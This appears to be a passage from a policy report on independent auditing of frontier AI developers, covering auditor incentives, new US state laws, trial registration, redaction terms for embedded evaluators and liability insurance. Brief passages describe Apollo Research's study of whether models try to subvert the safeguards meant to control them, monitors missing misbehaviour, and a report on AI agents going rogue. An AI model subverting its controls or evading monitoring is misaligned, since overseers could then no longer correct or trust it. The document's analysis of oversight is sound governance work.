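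Another option is a voluntary trust, like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions about what users can post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the Board still relies on Meta to add more when the money runs low. An evaluator with six years of funding might report problems freely for the first four years, then become more cautious as it gets closer to needing more money from the company.

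### How much an evaluator still has to lose

Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards that would reduce *F*, the effort model's term for what an auditor loses by reporting a flaw, even if developers kept paying their auditors. Auditors would not sell consulting to the companies they audit. People who moved between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before working on that developer's audits, so the hope of a job at the developer would tempt auditors less. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the developer, so a damaging report would not directly cost them money. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor.

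Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for much of their income. Other fields often consider a firm's independence at risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Staying below that level is hard with so few developers, since a firm with five equal clients gets 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues do not think such safeguards are enough. They want progress towards new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but do not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence.

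The earlier invented example shows why removing the fee may not be enough either. Extra effort cost the examiner $20,000, and reporting a flaw cost it $2 million in lost business. Suppose $1.2 million of that business was future evaluation fees, $500,000 was consulting and $300,000 was the value of access to the developer's next model. The table shows the expected return on the extra effort as each part disappears. The middle column keeps the original 5% chance that someone traces a missed flaw to the examiner, and the last column raises it to 20%, as regular back-checks might.

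| Arrangement | What the examiner loses by reporting a flaw (*F*) | Return with a 5% chance of tracing a miss | Return with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | $2 million | −$75,000 | $0 |
| A fund assigns and pays | $800,000 | −$15,000 | $60,000 |
| The examiner also sells no consulting | $300,000 | $10,000 | $85,000 |
| The examiner also has a legal right of access | $0 | $25,000 | $100,000 |

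Without back-checks, the extra $20,000 of work is worthwhile only in the last row. Back-checks alone are not enough, but combining them with the fund makes the work worthwhile even if the examiner still sells consulting. This fits Duflo and colleagues' view that the parts of their reform reinforced each other. The table depends on the numbers chosen, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back will always risk losing that invitation by reporting problems, whoever pays the fee.

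### Who picks and pays under the new laws

Several US states passed laws about independent AI evaluation in 2026, and Congress has two proposals. None of the laws passed so far stops a developer from choosing its own evaluator. The table's entries for Connecticut and the federal proposals come from Kalkar and colleagues, whose survey runs to October 2026, and its entry for the EU code comes from Brundage and colleagues. "None named" means the source mentions no payer.

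| Measure | Status | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | The company, if it wants an evaluation | The company may pay, at market rates |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 as a voluntary pilot | The state selects up to five IVOs | None named |
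| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | The Department of Commerce licenses IVOs | None named |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI licenses IVOs | None named |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, in use | The developer, if it can find a qualified one | None named |

Illinois goes furthest of the states. Large AI developers there must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York also regulate these developers but don't require such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

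Some of the Illinois rules would reduce *F*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor with a legal right to documents has less reason to please the developer to see them. But the ban on financial interests presumably does not cover the audit fee, and a developer that dislikes this year's report can look for another auditor next year.

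The final text of California's bill, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for becoming one. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't settle the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have made courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model had a certificate. That protection would have given developers more reason to look for whoever was most likely to grant one.

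The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. It bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters. This rules out the job offer in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical, but an auditor could still hope for an offer after the audit.

The two federal proposals would require evaluations twice a year. The discussion draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so an IVO that missed a flaw through carelessness would face little legal risk. In the effort model, this reduces *L*, the penalty for a miss, and could offset some of the benefit of licensing.

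The EU code asks the developers that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation. In return, regulators presume that signatories comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

Under most of these measures, a government certifies or licenses evaluators, but the company still hires them. Gujarat had the same system before the experiment, and it did not stop the false reports. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the rating agencies whose AAA ratings collapsed in 2008 also had official designations. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but the developer can still choose the most lenient of the rest.

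The new laws could work better than Gujarat's old rules. Gujarat's regulator believed the reports were useless and hardly looked at them. A state that inspected audits carefully and withdrew licences could make leniency risky. Illinois will also have only a few large developers to watch. But the state laws don't let the state assign an evaluator that a developer would not have chosen.

### Finding enough of the right evaluators

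One practical objection is that there are too few evaluators to assign. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in this work probably employed only a few hundred people full-time. Apollo Research had perhaps 15 to 20 staff. The EU code excuses developers who can't find a qualified evaluator, so under the code a shortage can become a reason not to have an evaluation.

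Strict rules on conflicts of interest make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand these models have worked for a developer or hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a recent employee could still do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

Better pay should attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new scheme than it needed, partly because it paid more than factories did. But those auditors already had the necessary skills, and people may need years to learn to evaluate AI models. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside some of the fund for training and for new organisations. If a law required a thorough audit of every model before there were enough evaluators, the audits would probably be quick and superficial. Applying the requirement to the largest developers first would reduce that risk.

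Assigned evaluators might also have the wrong skills. A lottery worked in Gujarat because any certified auditor could take the same samples. A test for help with biological weapons needs biologists, and a test of a developer's defences against hackers needs security specialists. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore license each IVO for particular kinds of work and let a committee choose among them. This would match evaluators to the work, but someone could abuse the committee's discretion. A reasonable compromise would be for the committee to decide which IVOs are competent and a lottery to pick one. With only two candidates, a lottery would do little for competition, but it would still prevent the developer from picking its favourite.

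An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. If an evaluator spends four weeks of a ten-week audit learning the developer's systems, 40% of the time produces no findings. If the same evaluator stays for three annual audits, the share falls to about 13%. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields such as financial auditing, where an auditor must first learn the client's books. But during a long assignment the two sides may become friends, and the evaluator may become reluctant to contradict its earlier approvals. Three years might be a sensible limit, though nobody has tested it for AI.

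### Cost and political control

Duflo and colleagues estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. In AI, the largest developers could probably afford a similar reform. AISI, one of the best-funded testers, has about £66 million a year. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split a budget that size equally, each would pay £11 million a year, far less than Anthropic expects to invest annually in its partnership with Accenture.

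California itself expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a 2025 version of the auditor scheme, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Smaller developers would find fees and delays harder to bear, so Kalkar and colleagues want a sliding scale.

Delay may be a bigger problem than the fees, because a process with bids, objections and arbitration could easily take longer than the roughly two months between a leading developer's releases. Assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year or more, instead of assigning one to each new model, would avoid most of the waiting.

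Political control is a more serious objection. Whoever assigns the work has power over all the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 a year from testing each of five developers' models. If the developers choose their own evaluators, a harsh report about one of them puts $400,000 at risk, but if a single administrator assigns all the work, an evaluator that displeases it could lose $2 million. A government that wanted its AI companies to succeed could quietly stop giving work to evaluators who found problems, and *F* would then be larger than before the reform.

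The White House has already put political pressure on testing, with a short-lived request to keep new models from Britain's testers. A government hostile to the industry could also push the other way by favouring evaluators who produce alarming reports.

Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with published rules, fixed terms, disclosure of conflicts and an annual audit of the fund. They suggest the body overseeing IVOs could sit outside government, like the nonprofit that accredits US engineering degrees. Somebody would still have to appoint its leaders. Choosing evaluators by lottery offers better protection, because a minister can influence much less once the list of competent evaluators is public. Another option is to have no single assigner, for example by letting insurers choose the evaluators of the developers they cover.

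### Keeping the developer's cooperation

Developers currently give evaluators access voluntarily, and some have given them a good deal. They might be less open with an unfamiliar evaluator sent by the state. Staff who would have told a trusted evaluator about a worrying log file might answer only the questions the law required them to answer.

In Gujarat, assigning auditors to factories did not seem to discourage them from submitting audits. About 70% of factories under the new rules submitted one in each of the two years, compared with 74% and then 64% of those under the old rules. Still, nearly a third of those under the new rules submitted nothing, although the penalty could be closure. Some of them said the law did not apply to them, and many employers in New York said the same about the law there. An AI evaluator also needs much more help from a developer than an auditor sampling chimney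 smoke needs from a factory, because the developer's staff know which records exist and what they mean.

A right of access, like the one in Illinois, helps evaluators get the documents they know to ask for. Letting evaluators report insufficient evidence, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, helps with the documents they don't know to ask for, but only if such a report has consequences. If a developer can still release the model and customers still buy it, the developer loses very little by being unhelpful.

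Assigned evaluators could work alongside the ones developers invite. METR could keep working inside Anthropic while an assigned evaluator did the compulsory audit. The developer would keep a partner it trusts, and the public would get a second opinion from someone the developer had not chosen. If both reports became public, readers could also check them against each other. In Illinois, however, the public will see only a high-level summary and a redacted version of the audit report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

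## Deciding in advance what is tested and what must be published

A developer that can keep an independent evaluator's findings private can hide a serious flaw from the public. Medicine had this problem with company-funded trials and tried to fix it mainly by making researchers announce a trial before running it.

### What trial registration prevents

The researchers enter the trial in a public register before the first patient joins. They state the treatments and doses, the number of patients, and the primary outcome (the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked). The register keeps dated copies of any later changes. ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register, opened in 2000.

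Registration would have exposed most of what the company did with the hypothetical antidepressant described earlier. Doctors would have known that there were four trials, not two. They could have seen that the second trial was supposed to measure depression, not sleep, and that the first was meant to include twice as many patients. The company could still have given the rival drug at a low dose, but the register would have shown the dose.

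In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. The trials' investigators had registered only the later trials.

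Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, researchers could have presented some of those benefits as the main result, and the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

But this is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain part of the drop. Patients in the later trials were already receiving better care, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out two other explanations, finding that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry funding made no difference to the results.

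A comparison of trials from the same period suggests that registration has a smaller effect. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) looked at 1,122 trials published in a single month and found that registered trials were about 13% less likely to report a positive result. Registration probably reduces selective reporting, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

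Registration also works only if researchers post their results and somebody reads them. US law requires many trials to post results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not fined anyone. Companies complied more often than universities, so a motive to hide bad results was not the only reason results were missing.

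In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had promised to measure. In 58 of them, the researchers had left out promised outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

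In AI testing, the developer controls its own system card. An outside evaluator may write its own report, but it usually relies on private information, and its contract with the developer determines how much of that information it can publish.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". On September 22, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of them was that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

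The companies were less generous in private negotiations. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

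Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

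The companies' positions may also have changed during the talks. The sources said both had wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how far apart the sides were, and the contracts that followed are better evidence.

### Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI

OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work at the company for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the safeguards meant to control them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning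 would reveal it.

Apollo will publish two reports on these questions. Mowshowitz quotes its summary of the rules:

- **Redactions.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion.
- **Unfavourable findings.** OpenAI may not ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them.
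- **Staff statements.** Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The protection for unfavourable findings is valuable, but OpenAI could comply with it and still weaken a report. Suppose Apollo concludes that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of misbehaviour, and its evidence is a set of training records. OpenAI can't remove the conclusion, but it may have a good reason to keep the records secret. Readers would then see the conclusion without the evidence, and OpenAI could dispute it without releasing the records.

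The rule about staff also has a sensible purpose, since an employee can be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. But suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can look for logs that prove it. If the logs are outside the agreed access, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said, and OpenAI can decline. The public might then learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A developer could also confirm reassuring statements and decline to confirm awkward ones, which would be another form of selective reporting. Apollo could make this visible by publishing how many confirmations it asked for and how many it received.

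Worried employees may never talk to Apollo, because they would have to let OpenAI know that they wanted to. According to NPR, if someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Apollo has already complained publicly about its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI said the pilot would provide models, training records, monitoring information and help from staff. If Apollo reports in the spring that it found no subversion, readers will at least know that it may have been able to examine very little.

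Another of the four assessors, the nonprofit Transluce, accepted a stricter limit. It has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive an unredacted copy. But Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Outsiders have no other way to test these models. If Transluce found a serious flaw in one, the public would have to rely on the committee to act on it.

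### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive access to private data, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

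METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it, which is a lot to ask because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

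The redactions do not seem to have protected Anthropic from criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A developer using its redaction rights to avoid embarrassment would have tried to remove that finding.

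Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement does a developer no harm and reveals no secrets, so a report without one should make readers suspicious.

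### What evaluators have asked for

Some evaluators have tried to settle such terms in advance so that none of them has to bargain alone. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including for independence, access and transparency. METR, SecureBio and Transluce are among the first to use it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Evaluators can adopt AEF-1 voluntarily, but it can't compel developers to offer acceptable terms.

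The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published in September sets five conditions for embedded evaluators:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and are not owned or governed by a developer. Transluce has editorial control at OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends.
2. **Several points of view.** Developers host more than one organisation and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with employees. OpenAI chose four, but they are mostly working on different questions, so there may be few findings to compare.
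3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Developers can redact for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to request redactions from Transluce is broader, since it covers "other non-public information".
4. **Protection from retaliation.** A developer can't punish an unflattering report with a lawsuit, and the evaluator can count on its funding continuing. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it hopes to return in 2027 for a larger assessment.
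5. **Access.** Evaluators see what a senior employee doing the same work would see, except for customers' private data. Transluce states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The transparency condition is the most important for readers because it lets them judge how well a developer meets the other conditions. An evaluator with poor access can do little harm if it can say so publicly, but if it is forbidden to describe its access, it may make a superficial check look thorough.

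Charnock and colleagues recommend similar rules, and add that evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every three months. They also want the developer to publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt. Regular reports would make it harder for a developer to hide a bad finding by delaying a report, because readers would notice the delay.

### A register for AI tests

These terms govern what happens after an outside evaluator finds something. Readers still wouldn't learn about tests that a developer ran itself and left out of its system card. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and a developer runs five independent tests that each have a 40% chance of detecting it. If the developer publishes all five results, there is a 92% chance that at least one will reveal the ability. But on average three of the tests will find nothing, and a system card that included only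 those would look reassuring.

A register for AI tests could work as follows:

1. **The tester files a plan first.** The plan names the safety claim under test, the version of the model, the safeguards in place, the method, the number of attempts and the score that would count as a failure. Apollo Research likewise proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's stated safety claims. A vague promise to "assess alignment" would not count as a plan.
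2. **Every plan gets a result.** If the tester abandons a test or changes the plan, the register shows when and why. Overdue results stay visibly overdue.
3. **The tester marks and explains each redaction.** The explanation gives the type of information removed, who asked for the cut and whether the conclusion depends on it.
4. **The tester may conclude that there is not enough evidence.** Without this option, an evaluator with poor access has to choose between a clean result and an accusation it cannot support.

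Each entry would also need some facts about the tester. Staufer and colleagues propose a format for these, the "audit card". It covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. For each, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues assessed scored 1.25 out of 2 for describing the scope of a test, but only 0.56 for stating assumptions. The cards can also list what would make a finding out of date, such as further training of the model.

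A register for AI tests would be easier to cheat than one for drug trials. Nobody can secretly run a four-year heart trial before registering it, but a developer can run an automated test in an afternoon and register only the tests it knows the model will pass. To guard against this, outside evaluators could write some of the tests and keep the questions secret. Embedded evaluators could also pick some tests at random from the developer's internal logs and check that each is on the register.

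Developers also run many minor tests during training. Registering all of them would be a burden, and a failure could get lost among thousands of trivial entries. A more sensible rule would require registration only for tests of serious dangers and any test that a developer cites as evidence of safety. If a developer decided afterwards to cite an unregistered test, readers could discount it, as they would an outcome that researchers added at the end of a trial.

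The best objection to deciding tests in advance is that evaluators often find the most important problems by accident. A red-teamer who notices something odd should follow it up, even if it was not in the plan. The register should therefore include unplanned findings, labelled as such. An unplanned discovery of a flaw can be just as convincing as a planned one, since others can try to reproduce it, but an unplanned clean result deserves much less trust because the tester might have chosen it from many.

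### What a developer can fairly keep secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A training method may have cost a lot of money to develop, and publishing it would also harm the public if it helped rivals build dangerous models sooner. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon should stay private. Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train the model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways for an evaluator to test a model without either party seeing the other's secrets.

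One person with experience of these arrangements told Reuters that, to judge the risk, an evaluator may need information the company regards as crucial intellectual property. But a reader usually needs those details less than the verdict and the reasons for trusting it.

| Subject | What the developer can withhold | What should stay public |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Code, data and techniques | Whether the conclusion depends on them |
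| Dangerous biology or hacking | The questions and the model's answers | The result, the pass mark and which safeguards were on |
| A security hole | Technical details until the developer fixes it | How serious it is, and the deadline for publishing more |
| An unreleased model | Its name and design | That someone tested it, and the verdict |
| Staff statements | Employees' names | Whether the company confirmed the statement |

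Computer security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. For AI models, 90 days may be too long, because customers might learn about a flaw only after the developer had replaced the model. The public could still get the verdict immediately and the details later.

Sometimes the verdict itself is sensitive. If rivals learn that AI has doubled a company's rate of progress, they know that something works, even if they don't know what. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion anyway, which suggests that developers can tolerate more openness about verdicts than their lawyers might advise.

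Someone other than the developer should still see the hidden evidence. Under Transluce's agreement, a board committee gets an unredacted copy, which is better than nothing, but the committee is part of the organisation being examined. A second evaluator, or a public authority with secure facilities, could read the full version and state publicly whether it supports the verdict. This would be especially useful for evidence like METR's, which two competent people might interpret differently.

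The precautions against leaks also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising embedded evaluators, restricting what they take off site and making them wait before they work for a rival. Employees may speak less freely with a supervisor in the room. A ban on working at two developers at once would also make an evaluator more dependent on a single host, and less able to notice that one company's monitoring is much weaker than another's. Restricting what evaluators take off site protects secrets with less harm to their work.

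A register would leave a dated record of who tested for a flaw, what access they had, and what they concluded, though it would not make anyone look harder. If the flaw later caused harm, investigators could use that record to work out who had missed it.

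## Making a missed problem costly to the examiner

A record of who missed a flaw will not make an examiner more careful unless the examiner loses something by missing it. Three terms of the effort model matter most here: the reward for finding a flaw (*R*), the chance that somebody traces a miss to the examiner (*t*), and the penalty if they do (*L*). A government can change *R* and *L* by changing how it pays auditors. Insurance changes *t* and *L*, and planted flaws mainly raise *t*.

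### Paying for catches or for not missing

A government could pay auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. This sounds efficient, because it pays only for results. Bova (2024), in *Both eyes open*, concludes that it could destroy the market for good auditing. The model has three steps:

1. Auditors choose whether to be thorough. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but its tools and staff leave it 1 unit worse off than a careless auditor, which catches nobody.
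2. Companies see which kind of auditor they have and decide whether to develop AI safely. They are racing each other, and cutting corners is faster but risks a disaster. An auditor that catches a company slows it down.
3. The government can't tell the two kinds of auditor apart, so it pays according to what happens.

The government can offer 1.2 units either as a bounty or as a payment that every auditor keeps unless it missed an unsafe company. Bova calls the bounty an "Adversarial" incentive and the payment a "Vigilant" one. The table shows what each auditor ends up with.

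| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: thorough auditor | Bounty: careless auditor | Payment unless it misses: thorough auditor | Payment unless it misses: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most. Under the bounty, a thorough auditor deters companies from cutting corners, which leaves it no violations to catch, so it would have done better by being careless. In Bova's simulation, 50 auditors and 50 companies copy whichever of their peers are doing well. No auditor stays thorough for long, and companies cut corners as if there were no audits. The effort model treats the chance of a flaw as fixed, but in this simulation good auditing lowers that chance and, with it, the auditor's reward.

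The other payment rewards the auditor for keeping companies safe, whether or not the auditor catches anyone. It has to satisfy *g* > *k* / (1 − *p*²), where *g* is the payment, *k* is the extra cost of being thorough, and *p* is a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If careless auditors catch no unsafe companies, any payment above the extra cost is enough. If they catch half, the payment must exceed the extra cost by more than a third.

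Even then, some auditors stop being thorough, because once companies are reliably safe, a careless auditor collects 1.2 for doing nothing. Some companies then start cutting corners again. Mixing the two payments doesn't help. Spending 10% of the money on bounties did little harm, but at 20% the market for thorough auditing collapsed. Bova warns that a reputation system could act as a hidden bounty if it gave the best ratings to auditors that caught the most companies. AI evaluators who become known for startling discoveries may already face this incentive.

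Several of the assumptions are doubtful for AI. Companies in the model choose whether to be unsafe, whereas many flaws in AI systems are accidental. A thorough evaluator would still find some of these flaws, so evaluators might continue to earn bounties. The payment also works less well in Bova's model with 10 companies than with 50, and only a handful of developers build the strongest AI systems.

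The most doubtful assumption is that the government always learns of a miss. If it learns of only one in 20, a careless auditor keeps the payment 95% of the time, and being thorough is worthwhile only if the payment is more than 20 times the extra cost.

Bova also considers fining auditors after a disaster. A large enough fine eliminates careless auditing except where the risk is very low. But if thorough auditors can't avoid the fine either, nobody will want to be an auditor.

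The Minnesota Legislature's bill *SF 4636* (2026) would impose such a penalty by requiring the state to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified causes material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent. The IVO could lose all its future business, which makes *L* large. However, the state may let the IVO fix the problem first, and the rule doesn't distinguish between a careless IVO and an unlucky one.

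### Making an insurer pay for the harm

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs) have a "key design flaw", because developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would then assess the risk, and could lose their own capital if they underestimated it.

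An insurer would examine the developer, or hire somebody to do it, and then set a premium. If the model caused harm for which the developer was liable, the insurer would pay. Nobody would have to prove that the insurer should have noticed the flaw, because the contract states who pays.

The Institute for Law & AI also draws an analogy with fire insurance. A fireproof house protects its neighbours too, but its owner doesn't benefit from that and so spends too little on fireproofing. A company that insures the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. In the same way, an insurer with several developers as clients might pay for research that no single developer would fund.

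An insurer has more reason to look for problems when missing them could lose it more money. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $500 million, one model in ten has a serious flaw, and an extra $1 million of testing adds 50 percentage points to the chance of finding it. If a missed flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $500 million claim, it costs the insurer $50 million on average. The extra $1 million of testing returns an average of $2.4 million, after accounting for the $2 million in profit the insurer would lose from that client if it reported a flaw.

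Now suppose the flaw has only a 1% chance of causing harm, but the harm would total $100 billion. The insurer still pays at most $500 million, so the same testing returns $150,000 and isn't worth doing. It would return about $50 million if the insurer had to pay for the whole disaster. Compulsory insurance therefore gives the examiner a strong reason to look for likely, moderate harms, but much less reason to look for the rare disasters that developers also have little reason to look for.

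An insurer pays only what the developer legally owes. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, current US law generally makes AI developers liable only if the victim can prove that they skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. AI has few well-established precautions, so compulsory insurance might change little unless lawmakers also made developers liable for more.

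### What insurers know, and what they sell

Insurers usually set premiums from records of past losses, but AI has a short record. The same problem arose with cyberattacks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, most victims kept attacks secret because the law did not require them to report the attacks, so insurers could not tell how often attacks happened or how much damage they did. Most early policies covered only data breaches, which state laws did require companies to report. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones.

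CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safety controls they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to check clients' security that would have let them reduce the risk rather than just price it. This precedent weakens the case for expecting insurers to become good examiners.

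A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers can't yet cover catastrophic AI risk because they have no trusted outside assessment of it, and that independent verification would provide one. If so, insurers would still need evaluators, but they could hire them in place of the developer. An insurer with $500 million at stake has more use for an accurate report than the developer does.

For now, some large insurers are trying to avoid the risk. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, blamed the difficulty of seeing inside a "black box".

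Other insurers sell cover for everyday accidents. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that HSB, part of the insurance group Munich Re, has launched a policy for small and medium businesses. One of its examples is a chatbot whose faulty installation instructions for an appliance cause water damage. A policy like this gives the insurer no reason to check whether a model could help someone make a virus.

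Leading developers are also unlikely to buy much insurance voluntarily. The founders of a would-be insurer concluded in *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* that these companies are large enough to bear most of their own losses and understand the risk far better than an insurer could.

Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* says insurers also want businesses to adopt AI because it gives them a new market. An insurer that wants to sell policies might be as reluctant as a rating agency to upset a big client. Unlike a rating agency, an insurer has to pay claims if it misjudges the risk, which gives it a reason to look for problems anyway. But the employee who sells the policy may collect a bonus years before any claim arrives, and an insurer can protect itself by excluding dangerous risks from the policy without examining them.

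### Losses too large for an insurer

Governments could cover losses that insurers can't afford. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, a pool run by the industry for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme disasters. Trout (2024) suggests a compulsory government programme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. The fee would reflect the risk, and Trout recommends basing it on the computing power used.

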